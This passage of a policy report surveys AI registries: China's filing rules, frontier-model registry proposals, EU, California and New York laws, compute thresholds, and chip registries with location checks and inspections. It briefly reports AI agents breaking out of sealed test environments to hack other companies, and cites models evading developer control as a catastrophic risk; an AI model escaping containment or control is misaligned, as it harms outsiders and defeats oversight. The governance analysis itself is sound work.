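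Many Chinese developers release open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and run. The generative AI measures have no separate rule for these models and regulate services to the mainland public, so a developer that only publishes the files has a good argument that it need not file. A company that uses the files to run a public chatbot must file. A developer that offers the model through a programming interface also counts as a service provider. The registry does not cover people who download a model for private use, or copies that leave China.

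The requirement to build on a filed model is a larger obstacle for foreign open-weight models. A Chinese start-up can download and experiment with one, but under the 2024 document it should not offer the public a service based on that model unless somebody has filed it.

Article 20 of the measures provides for "technical measures", which in practice means blocking, against foreign services that reach China from abroad and break the rules. A foreign company that wants to enter the market lawfully can make a full filing, which according to Sabio's *What is China's AIGC Filing?* can affect its choice of Chinese operating company, where it hosts the service and how it moderates content. Sabio's firm sells help with these procedures. *The Complete Guide to China's AIGC Registration*, also by Sabio, describes the easier course of building the product on a model that a Chinese developer has already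 filed, which usually requires only registration.

Apple made a full filing for Apple Intelligence, which the CAC listed on 15 July 2026 among seven services that run on phones, more than 20 months after Apple had introduced it in the United States. Samsung and five Chinese phone makers filed the others. *苹果Apple智能完成备案* (每日新闻摘录, 2026), a Chinese news digest, reports that Apple filed through a subsidiary in Shanghai. According to its headline, the features were still some way from reaching users. The filing covered only phones, and Apple completed another for its tablets and laptops in November (第一财经 [Yicai], *Apple智能”生成式人工智能服务新增苹果平板、笔记本电脑两类场景，已完成备案*, 2026).

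## Registries of frontier models

A registry of frontier models would show a government who is building the most capable general-purpose AI models and what those models can do. It would cover far fewer products than China's filing system, which applies to chatbots and other services that reach the public. Researchers published two proposals for such a registry in 2023 and 2024. The EU has since begun requiring developers to notify it of their largest models. In November 2026 New York opened a registration portal for large developers, though its registry lists companies rather than models.

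### The two proposals

Hadfield and colleagues published their proposal four months after OpenAI released GPT-4, and suggested requiring registration for models with capabilities near or slightly above GPT-4's. Developers of these models would confidentially disclose each model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities to the registry, but would not hand over the model or the data itself. A developer that gave an inadequate or deceptive description would at least lose its registration. That penalty would be severe, because the proposal would also make it illegal to deploy an unregistered model or use its services. The registry would start in a secure office of a federal department such as Commerce, Energy or Homeland Security.

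McKernon and colleagues, who include Hadfield, worked out the details a year later. In their plan, a developer registers a model before giving the public access to it. They suggest example thresholds that left out every model released before 2024. A model would qualify if it met any one of these conditions:

- Its training took at least 10²⁶ FLOP.
- It trained on at least 10¹⁴ tokens, which are words or pieces of words.
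- It uses at least 10¹² parameters at a time. Parameters are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts.
- Its training took at least 10²³ FLOP, and it either trained mainly on data about a high-risk field or has been shown to make dangerous work in one easier. The fields are nuclear technology, chemical weapons, biology, cyberattacks, and AI that can copy or improve itself.

The developer would report these quantities and describe the model's general design, intended uses, hardware and security measures. It would also say which parts of the model it had released for download and how it monitors for problems after release. The plan does not require any specific safety test, on the grounds that existing tests are too immature, but the developer would have to share the results of any tests it had run. It would confirm or correct each entry twice a year.

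Almost all the information in the registry would stay secret, apart from whether a given model is registered. Test results could help someone misuse a model, and details of its design could help competitors or encourage them to race. Registered developers would receive a digital certificate and a logo to display.

McKernon and colleagues rely mainly on business customers for enforcement, with fines as a second measure. They think prosecuting every person who uses an unregistered chatbot would waste public money. But a phone maker that faces a penalty for building one into its products will ask the developer for a contractual guarantee that the model is registered. Customers' duty to check registration could begin six to twelve months after the registry opens, to give them time to learn about it.

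### Drugs, aircraft and other industries

Both proposals treat registration as normal for risky products, but the timing varies between industries. According to McKernon and colleagues, American companies must register a new drug before clinical trials and a pesticide before manufacturing it, and regulators review nuclear facilities from the design phase. Under their proposal, an AI developer would register a model much later, after finishing it and shortly before releasing it to the public. McKernon and colleagues accept that a model could cause harm before then, but they chose the later date because early entries would be unreliable and developers abandon many experimental models. In the long term, they want governments to see models during development too.

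Chemical regulation is a precedent for registration thresholds based on quantity. Companies that make or import more than one tonne of a chemical a year in the EU must register it. Because a gram of one chemical can be more dangerous than a tonne of another, the EU also asks for toxicological data. Training compute is a similarly rough guide to the danger of an AI model, but there is no supplementary test for AI as well established as those in toxicology.

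The US Federal Aviation Administration issues a type certificate for an aircraft design, then gives each aircraft built to that design its own registration number. The AI proposals register only something like the design. One entry could cover thousands of copies of a model running at once, and would not show where they were or who was using them.

Fines under drug registration can also be large. In 2009, Pfizer paid $2.3 billion for promoting drugs for uses outside their registration. McKernon and colleagues put the fine at 4.6% of the company's annual turnover.

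### Calculating training compute

A common formula gives a good estimate of the computation needed to train a language model:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, to make a prediction. Working out how to adjust the parameters then takes about four more.

Training a model with 200 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³), or 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. This is above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ and below the 10²⁶ that California and New York use. With the same data, the model would need about 1.1 trillion parameters to reach the higher threshold.

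Many models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the formula counts only those. A model with a trillion parameters that uses 50 billion per token takes 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train on 30 trillion tokens. It is five times as large as the first model but falls below both thresholds.

The formula also leaves out reinforcement learning and other training that developers do after this first stage. New York's law, in the text published by the New York State Senate, counts that training. A model that took 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP in the first stage and 1.5 × 10²⁵ afterwards therefore crosses New York's threshold with a total of 1.05 × 10²⁶ FLOP, although neither stage crosses it alone.

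Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, ask whether a model's training total should include computation lost when a training run fails. If a run planned at 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP fails halfway and the developer starts again, the developer uses 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, but only 8 × 10²⁵ of it goes into the finished model. They also ask whether to count computation used to generate synthetic training data. A recital in the EU's AI Act includes it, while New York's definition does not mention it. Such differences could put the same model above a threshold in one jurisdiction and below it in another, and could give developers a reason to stay just under the threshold. Regulators would also need evidence from the chips to check a developer's total.

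### What the law requires now

The United States briefly had a national reporting duty. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. They had to describe their training plans, who held the model's files and how the files were protected, and the results of tests in which people tried to provoke dangerous behaviour. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed collecting this information quarterly, along with plans for the following six months. The department had not finalised the rule when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

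The EU's duty has a firmer basis because it is part of the AI Act. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that total or learning that the model will reach it. The provider can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can designate models below the threshold. Unlike the two American proposals, the Act gives providers of such models other duties, including testing them, reducing their risks and protecting them from theft. The Commission must publish and update a list of these models. The duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to fine model providers a year later.

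California's SB 53 does not require registration. The law took effect in January 2026, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) says the law's main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, including later fine-tuning. These developers must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks, and a report on each new frontier model when they release it. They must also report serious incidents and send the state's emergency services office summaries of the risks from using their models internally.

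New York's RAISE Act now resembles SB 53. When Governor Hochul signed it in December 2025, she had already agreed with the legislature to amend it. She objected that it imposed broad duties on large models "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the amended version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

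New York's amended act uses the same revenue and compute thresholds as California's and adds a registry. Under the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current statement on file. The statement gives the company's names, addresses, contacts and major owners. A privately held company must list everyone who owns at least 5% of it or has done so in the past five years. The company must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if important details change. The state will publish a list of the developers that have filed.

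| Law | Models it covers | What the government receives | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ FLOP, or designated by the Commission | Notification of each model | A list of models, which the Commission must publish |
| SB 53 (California) | More than 10²⁶ FLOP | Internal-use risk summaries and incident reports | Each large developer's framework and reports on new models |
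| RAISE Act (New York, from 2027) | More than 10²⁶ FLOP | The same, plus a statement from each large developer | The same, plus a list of large developers |

The registry belongs to DIGIT, a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services, which opened its portal on 10 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). A company that fails to file, or files false information and doesn't correct it, faces a penalty of $1,000 a day. Over a year this comes to $365,000, or 0.07% of the revenue of the smallest company the duty covers. A fine as large relative to revenue as Pfizer's would be $23 million for the same company. If a large developer fails to transmit a required document, which may include the registration statement, the attorney general can also seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for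 each later one.

The act does not require customers to check the list, so a New York bank could buy a model from an unregistered developer without breaking the law. The state would have to find unregistered developers on its own. This should not be difficult, since Ball and Ramakrishnan count only five to ten American companies at the frontier.

Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law, which takes effect in 2027. *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

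Congress has not replaced the revoked federal duty. A bill that Representatives Lieu and Moran proposed in summer 2026 would require developers to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut down their systems, according to Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, comes closer to registration because it would bar developers from releasing an advanced model unless they took part in a testing programme at the Department of Energy. The White House opposes what it calls a patchwork of state laws, and an executive order of December 2025 created a task force to challenge them in court.

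### Models that a company never releases

A company can use a powerful model to write code, conduct research or trade on financial markets without offering it to anyone else. McKernon and colleagues would require registration only before public release, so their registry would miss such a model. Even a model still in testing can harm outsiders. In September 2026 Spangler reported that AI agents had in several cases broken out of supposedly sealed test environments and hacked other companies.

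The EU's rules have a similar gap. They apply to models that a provider places on the market, and a recital excludes a model used only for internal processes, provided those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A developer that intends to sell its model must notify the Commission once it knows training will cross the threshold, but one that plans to keep the model for its own research may not have to.

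New York covers internal use better because a large developer needs a current registration statement even to develop a frontier model in the state. The developer must also send DIGIT a summary of any assessment it makes of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as a model evading its developer's control. But the registration statement doesn't list models, so DIGIT will learn of a secret one only if the developer mentions it in a summary.

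### Downloadable and altered models

A developer can cut off access to a dangerous model on its own servers, but not to copies that people have already downloaded. Removing a downloadable model from a registry might persuade large companies and cloud providers to stop using it, but private users could keep running it unnoticed. McKernon and colleagues therefore expect governments to demand stronger evidence of safety before such models are released. Their proposed registry would identify which models need that evidence, but would not give officials the power to delay a release.

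Developers also change their models after registering them. Requiring a full entry for every small update would create too much paperwork for both the developer and the registry operator. McKernon and colleagues propose an approach taken from drug registration, where one entry can cover pills that differ only in dose. A developer could register a family of similar models and describe the most capable ones in full. It would submit another full entry when a new version exceeded the previous best by, for example, 20% in size, compute, training data or a dangerous capability. For smaller changes, it would report only the new version's name. A model released more than two years after the family's first registration would have to be registered under a new family.

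If developers may measure the 20% increase from the latest version, three successive increases of 19% would make a model 69% larger without requiring a full entry. Measuring from the last full entry would close this loophole.

Developers might also put all their models into one family to save work. To discourage this, McKernon and colleagues would hold every model in a family to the strictest requirement that any member triggers. A small translation model would then need the same security as a large model in the same family that could help with cyberattacks, so the developer would have a reason to register them separately.

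New York leaves more of this judgement to the developer. The New York State Senate's *Transparency requirements* (2026) calls for a new public report on any "substantially modified" model, but each large developer explains in its own framework how it decides whether a change is substantial. Changes by outsiders are harder to cover because the law's definition of a frontier developer counts only the computing power that a company itself uses or intends to use. A company that downloads a frontier model and removes its safeguards with a little extra training would therefore not have to register.

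### Capability gained after training

Ball and Ramakrishnan's main objection to compute thresholds is that training compute no longer predicts capability well. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that works through a problem step by step before answering. It performs better on many tasks when given more time to work on them, with no change in training compute. A much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding, though it was almost certainly trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP.

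A model can also improve when someone connects it to other software or has many copies work together. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that hundreds of small models running in parallel might be as dangerous as one large model, although none would reach the threshold. A twice-yearly update would record such gains only if the developer had tested for them.

A threshold based directly on dangerous capabilities would avoid this problem, but Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that it would reward developers for not testing their models. A company that never tested whether its model could help make a biological weapon would have no result to report. The EU combines the two approaches by using compute as the standard test and letting the Commission designate a smaller model on other evidence, such as its capabilities or its number of business users. This makes the system more flexible, but it relies on the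 Commission noticing the model.

### Registering companies instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan conclude that regulation should apply to large AI developers as companies. They suggest, for example, covering any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on general AI research and development. They compare this with banking, where products change quickly and a failure in the bank's procedures can make a safe product risky overnight. By contrast, a drug manufacturer's actions rarely make a drug more dangerous after it leaves the factory.

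Some dangers have little to do with any one model. A foreign government might steal a valuable training method from a company, or an employee might sabotage the company's safety systems. A registry that described only models would not record these events. A company could instead report at regular intervals on all its models and precautions, and file a separate report before any decision likely to bring a large gain in capability. Officials would then no longer have to decide whether an update counted as a new model.

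A company might try to avoid the rules by dividing its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already know how to treat connected companies as one, and that evasion would be obvious among so few firms. New York likewise counts affiliates' revenue as part of a developer's revenue. Because New York's threshold is based on revenue, however, a laboratory with billions of dollars from investors and no product to sell would fall below it, though the laboratory would meet the spending test.

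The approach works less well if dangerous capabilities spread to smaller developers. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer for models behind the frontier. They would favour using AI to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure if such models became highly dangerous, and they doubt that restrictions on possessing models would work without close international cooperation.

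Customers also cannot tell from a list of companies whether the model on offer is the one the developer tested, and investigators cannot use the list to match an accident to a particular version. A registry could avoid both problems by registering the company and listing its models under its entry, with a hash of each version.

### Objections and replies

Developers may object that registration diverts staff from research, and that having several registries multiplies the work. McKernon and colleagues answer that a registry should ask mainly for information developers already have, and that countries should recognise each other's registrations. New York follows part of this advice by letting a developer use an existing model report to meet its publication duty. It also charges large developers for the cost of administering the law. Because so few companies share that cost, each could pay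 more in charges than it spends on filling in the forms.

A model's design and training methods may be worth billions to a competitor. Confidential registration protects them but reduces outside scrutiny. American drug regulators make a similar compromise when they publish a drug's approval but withhold proprietary details. New York tries to preserve some scrutiny by letting developers black out trade secrets and security details in the documents they publish, but generally requiring them to explain why and keep the full text for five years.

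Even a confidential registry could be a target for theft. McKernon and colleagues warn that a leak could reveal where a company keeps its computers, who has access to a model and how testers got it to do something dangerous. They would have a registry collect only what regulators need, and neither proposal calls for storing the models. The remaining information still needs strong protection, but Governor Hochul announced DIGIT's first full-time employee only in September 2026. In *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, Narayan (2026) suggests that states pass confidential reports to each other through an existing platform for financial regulators. A secure shared channel would be safer than improvised exchanges, but each additional office with access could leak the reports.

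Registration could also protect large companies from competition, because they can afford lawyers more easily than a start-up can. A high threshold largely prevents this today, but as computing becomes cheaper, a fixed number of FLOP will cover smaller developers. To address this, SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, added a second condition that training must have cost more than $100 million. New York's revenue threshold spares small companies from registering, and a separate provision exempts academic research at accredited colleges and universities in the state. Smaller developers that train frontier models must still publish a basic report on each one and report serious incidents.

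In the United States, a developer could also argue that forced disclosure violates its freedom of speech. In December 2025, Trump ordered officials to look for state AI laws that violate it in this way. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court gave states considerable freedom to require factual and uncontroversial information in advertising. But in 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they handled hate speech and misinformation, because the law required them to express views on disputed subjects. New York's registration statement is easier to defend, since it covers names, addresses and owners. A developer would have a better case against having to publish its assessment of catastrophic risk, although the state could reply that the developer chooses its own methods and reaches its own conclusions.

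## Registries of AI chips and computing power

When a developer reports how much computation it used to train a model, outsiders can check the figure against little besides the chips it used. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised processors, which companies have to make, sell, house and power. A chip registry would record each processor, its owner and its location. No government yet runs a complete one. But in early December 2026 the US Congress was close to requiring location checks or inventories for advanced chips sold abroad, and Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, had just announced location checks for some of its customers.

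### Why chips are easier to register than models

Anyone with a model's files can quickly make a copy that works as well as the original, but very few companies can make advanced chips. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made over 90% of them as of 2023, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. Shavit (2023) estimated in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* that fewer than two dozen factories worldwide could make chips with features small enough for efficient AI training. A registry operator with access to those factories could count nearly every new chip before it reached a buyer.

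Chips are also fairly easy to track after they are sold. Makers often burn a serial number into each chip, and an inspector can read it on the chip or through software. Because the chips are expensive and need a lot of power and cooling, most buyers are data-centre operators, which can report transfers and receive inspectors. Shavit's plan would not cover the processors in gaming computers or the few data-centre chips that individuals buy.

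### From the factory to the scrapyard

Shavit designed a chip registry that governments could use to oversee companies or each other. A chip would pass through it as follows:

1. Monitors count the chips that each factory makes, for example by filming the key machines continuously, as nuclear inspectors do at fuel plants.
2. The factory ships its wafers, the silicon discs that hold many unfinished chips, to other companies for cutting and packaging. If any go missing, the last company to hold them is responsible.
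3. When a finished chip reaches the company that will use it, the operator enters its serial number and owner in the registry.
4. The owner reports any resale or damage, and the operator updates the entry.
5. Inspectors pick entries at random and ask the owners to produce those chips.

Inspectors compare a chip's serial number with the registry to confirm that the owner has not secretly resold the chip, and they look for physical tampering. Owners that don't want inspectors in their data centres could remove the storage drives from the servers and send the servers to a neutral site for inspection.

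Reports of scrapped chips need particular care because an owner could report working chips as destroyed and then sell them. Shavit proposes investigating any owner that loses a large number of chips at once. Requiring owners to produce the remains, or a certificate from an approved recycler, would also cover smaller losses.

A dishonest owner might copy a genuine serial number onto another chip, as can happen with number plates. One possible remedy is a physical unclonable function, a circuit that derives an identifier from tiny accidental differences in the silicon. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of 20 ways to monitor or control AI hardware, notes that this technique needs more research. It rates chip registries in general as "near-term", meaning that they need engineering work but no fundamental research.

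### What 300 checks can find

Suppose a registry lists a million chips and 1% of them are missing. Each random check has a 99% chance of picking a chip that is in place. The chance that 300 checks all do so is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so inspectors who make 300 checks have about a 95% chance of discovering that at least one chip is missing.

The number of checks depends on the share of chips missing and hardly at all on the size of the registry:

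| Share of registered chips missing | Checks needed for a 95% chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

If inspectors find all 300 chips they look for, others in the registry may still be missing, but probably fewer than 1%. In a registry of a million, that could be almost 10,000 chips. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, can perform about 10¹⁵ floating-point operations a second. At 40% of that speed, 10,000 H100s could perform 1.3 × 10²⁶ operations in a year, enough to train a model above the threshold in California's and New York's laws. Inspectors who check 300 chips would miss a hidden project of this size about 5% of the time. They would miss one with 1,000 chips about 74% of the time, although it would need ten years to do as much computation.

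The calculations also assume that owners cannot predict which chips inspectors will ask for, or move chips between sites in time for each inspection. One missing chip proves little by itself, since it may be out for repair or a clerk may have mistyped its number.

Shavit mainly aimed to detect forbidden training on registered chips. A program built into each chip would record, at random moments, a hash of the part of the model in its memory. The developer would later have to show a record of a permitted training run that could have produced that hash. Inspectors need to examine only one chip from a forbidden run, so large runs are the easiest to catch. Shavit calculated that in a stock of 100,000 H100s, 60 inspections a year would give a 90% chance of catching a run of 1.27 × 10²⁶ FLOP. For a run the size of GPT-3's, about 400 times smaller, the same chance would require 24,300 inspections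 a year.

With a stock of ten million faster chips worldwide, detecting a training run of about 10²⁵ FLOP would take roughly 232,000 chip inspections a year. If each inspector handled 1,000 chips a year, this would require 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. A workforce of this size is therefore realistic, though it would have to grow with the number of chips. Proving that a developer's training record is genuine without repeating the whole run remains an unsolved problem. Shavit left it to future research, and three years later Ansari's survey found that it still needed research and development.

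### Chips that never entered the registry

If the owners of 50,000 chips never registered them, inspectors could check every one of the million entries and find nothing wrong.

Finding unregistered chips requires a count from outside the registry. The best is a count of the factory's output, because any chip that left the factory but has no registry entry is unaccounted for. Customs records can also show unusual flows of chips through third countries. Large data centres give off heat that infrared cameras can detect and use electricity that utilities measure. But Ansari points out that power use alone cannot distinguish AI training from climate simulation, and that nobody has published the rate of false alarms.

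None of these methods deals well with older chips. Makers had already sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips by 2023, and Shavit warned that governments might be unable to locate many of them. A registry that began in 2027 would start with many more chips missing, and the gap would shrink only as those chips wore out or became too slow to matter.

The registry can also list the wrong owner for a chip. According to CSIS, the Chinese technology company Huawei allegedly obtained more than two million chips from TSMC through front companies. A factory count would have included those chips, but the registry would have listed the front companies as their owners unless its operator had investigated who controlled those companies.

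### Locating a chip by signal delay

Inspectors cannot visit every chip, but a server can check a chip's location remotely. It sends the chip a random number, the chip signs the number with a secret key and sends it back, and the server measures the time taken. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a server in Singapore receives a valid answer after four milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 1,200 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 600 kilometres and cannot be in Guangzhou, about 2,600 kilometres away.

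An owner can make a chip seem farther away than it is by delaying its answer, but cannot make it seem nearer. A slow answer may mean that the chip has moved or that the network is busy, so the operator has to repeat the test or use another server. The method also locates the secret key rather than the chip itself, so if someone extracted the key, another computer could answer in the chip's place.

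Ansari's survey cites Brass and Aarne's estimate that several dozen servers around the world would be enough, at a total cost below $1 million over several years. The survey rates the software version as near-term and a version that resists physical tampering as needing more research.

Nvidia has since put the software version to wider use. Its Fleet Intelligence tool covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips and combines signal delay with other server data, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). This is a substantial trial, but it mostly shows that the method works when owners cooperate. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports an estimate from the research centre CSET that such methods are accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is enough to tell Malaysia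 from China, but not Singapore from Johor Bahru, the Malaysian city across the strait, or one data centre from its neighbour.

### Attestation by the chip

Attestation is a signed report from a chip about its identity and the software it is running. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) describes the standard arrangement, in which an attester produces the evidence, a verifier checks it, and a relying party acts on the result. In a chip registry, the chip would be the attester, the registry operator could be the verifier, and a regulator or customer would be the relying party.

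Nvidia's H100 chip already has the main components that a registry would need to verify its entries. Nvidia fuses a secret key into each chip at the factory, and at start-up the chip checks that its built-in software was signed by Nvidia. Cloud companies use these features to assure customers that nobody else can read their data. A registry could use them to confirm that the chip answering a query is the one it has listed, and that nobody has replaced the program that records the chip's activity.

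Ansari found two obstacles to relying on attestation for regulation. First, as of April 2026, the protected mode on AI chips did not yet work for jobs spread over several chips, and frontier training uses thousands. Second, the existing features protect against other users of the same cloud, but not against an owner who can take the chip apart.

How much this second weakness matters depends on who owns the chips. Ansari argues that properly enforced software signing can stop most companies that only want to avoid a reporting duty. A government with a specialised laboratory could defeat the protections on a single chip, but doing so thousands of times would be impractical. A hidden flaw added by a government at the factory would be more worrying, because it would affect every chip in a production run. The survey therefore recommends making chips tamper-evident and does not expect them to be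 tamper-proof.

### Customers who rent computing power

Developers can use chips they do not own. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) records Senator Tim Scott citing reports of Chinese developers using advanced American chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. Such use would not show up in a chip registry, since each chip's recorded location and owner would be correct.

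Cloud providers would have to supply the missing information. Under know-your-customer rules like those for banks, a provider would verify who a large customer is, who ultimately owns it and what it wants the computing power for. Providers already know how many chip-hours each customer buys, because they charge for them, and they can suspend accounts. They could raise an alert when a customer nears a set total, without looking at the customer's data or code.

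Ansari rates these checks as near-term. Each provider could introduce them easily, but a customer can divide its work among several providers. The survey cites an analysis of the language model BLOOM by the research organisation RAND. Training BLOOM took about 5.8 × 10²³ FLOP, which a developer could in theory split into 58 jobs of 10²² FLOP, each too small to attract attention. Providers would notice only if they pooled their records, for example in a shared registry of large customers, which would contain a great deal of confidential business information.

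A provider can also try to recognise training from a job's use of power, memory and network connections. Software has identified training with 95% accuracy in tests, but nobody has systematically tested such software against customers who disguise their work.

### Registries of data centres

A registry of data centres would contain thousands of entries instead of millions, and the registry's staff could confirm them by looking at the buildings. Existing requirements to report data centres come mainly from energy policy. Under the EU's 2023 Energy Efficiency Directive, operators of data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment must report their size, energy use and water use to a European database each year, with an exception for defence. The European Commission publishes only combined figures.

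An Nvidia server with eight H100s draws about 10 kilowatts, so the European threshold corresponds to roughly 400 of these chips. President Biden's order on AI, since revoked, set a much higher threshold, requiring companies to report clusters capable of 10²⁰ operations a second, or about 100,000 H100s. A 2025 Texas law requires customers requesting a grid connection of 75 megawatts or more, enough for some 60,000 H100s, to disclose similar requests they have made elsewhere in the state. The law is meant to help plan the electricity supply, and covers factories as well as data centres.

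Comparing a chip registry with the European database or the Texas disclosures could reveal unregistered chips, even though neither source lists individual chips. Suppose a site draws 50 megawatts and its owner has registered 10,000 H100s there. The servers for those chips would need only about 12.5 megawatts. Cooling and other computers might account for the rest, but an inspector would have a good reason to visit.

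### The law in December 2026

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. The restrictions apply when a company exports a chip, but do not themselves provide a way to check where it goes later. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate on 3 December that he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

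The Chip Security Act is meant to add checks after export. The version Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025 required chips to have location verification within 180 days, according to PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act*. It also allowed the Commerce Department to keep a record of each exported chip's location and current user, which would amount to a chip registry. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version on 26 March 2026, a week after prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers (Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026)).

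The revised version gives the department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported chips. The department could choose location signals, but could also accept on-site audits or inventories. The blogger Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, criticises the bill for calling these audits "periodic" without requiring them to be random or at short notice. This is a serious flaw, because the sampling calculation no longer holds if owners know when inspectors will come.

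On 4 December the bill was still pending but had a good chance of passing. Congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century, and on 3 December Scott had given the last approval needed (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). The same package includes the AI Overwatch Act, which would ban sales of Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months and address remote use of chips in foreign data centres.

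Another bill, the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, could help find chips that sampling misses by rewarding people who report smuggling. An employee may know about a room full of unregistered chips even if inspectors have no reason to visit it. The Senate had passed the bill by May, according to Senator Warner's office (2026).

The Commerce Department has issued rules on remote access to AI servers, which particularly affect Malaysia and Singapore. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that Nvidia plans to apply the rules worldwide.

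### Nvidia as a gatekeeper

On 30 November Nvidia announced that "neoclouds" (newer companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States would have to use Fleet Intelligence, a free tool. Nvidia gave no starting date. Cloud providers must join the monitoring programme to qualify as official partners, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. Nvidia will also send inspectors to customers' sites, according to Udinmwen (2026), *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

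Nvidia has more power than most regulators over companies that rent out AI chips, because they depend on getting its next generation of chips. Browser makers have similar power over certificate authorities, but unlike them, Nvidia loses a sale whenever it turns a customer away. It also has little power over someone who buys its chips second-hand and does not want to be a partner. Nvidia's new head of compliance will report to the board as well as to Huang, which may help somewhat (Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*). Outsiders would still need access to the records to judge how strictly Nvidia applies its rules.

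### Objections from chip makers and security specialists

The Semiconductor Industry Association, of which Nvidia is a member, wrote in March that the bill's tracking requirements were "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia's own staff told him privately, though not in writing, that they could do the tracking. Nvidia's announcement two weeks later makes his account easier to believe. The association's objection now applies mainly to tracking chips whose owners resist it.

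Trade associations also want proof that the technology works at global scale before the law requires it. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, calls this a Catch-22 because only deployment could provide such proof. Starting with one country or one type of chip would get around the problem.

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* objects that location features could give attackers a new way into the systems that run on these chips. The Action Fund replies that chips already send out data such as their temperature and power use, so a location check adds little. This is a reasonable answer for a program that only signs and returns a number, but it does not cover the remote off-switch that some researchers have proposed for chips that fail a location check. An attacker who took control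 of the switch could shut down data centres. Ansari also expects many countries to reject a device that would let a few chip-producing states do the same to them.

### Trade secrets and privacy

The registry would reveal how many chips each company owns and where it keeps them. Competitors could use this to work out a company's plans, and an enemy could use it to choose targets. The registry would probably have to be confidential, so that only inspectors could see it, and perhaps buyers checking that the seller of a second-hand chip is its registered owner. Shavit's scheme protects models by having developers submit hashes of their training records. Developers would open the actual records only on a computer that both sides trust and that has no outside connection.

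Recording the location of a data-centre chip reveals little about any individual. Customer checks are more intrusive because a provider has to ask who its customers are and what they are doing. Ansari concludes that no technique can offer both perfect privacy and perfect verification. A high threshold for the checks would at least spare students and small companies.

### Chinese-made chips

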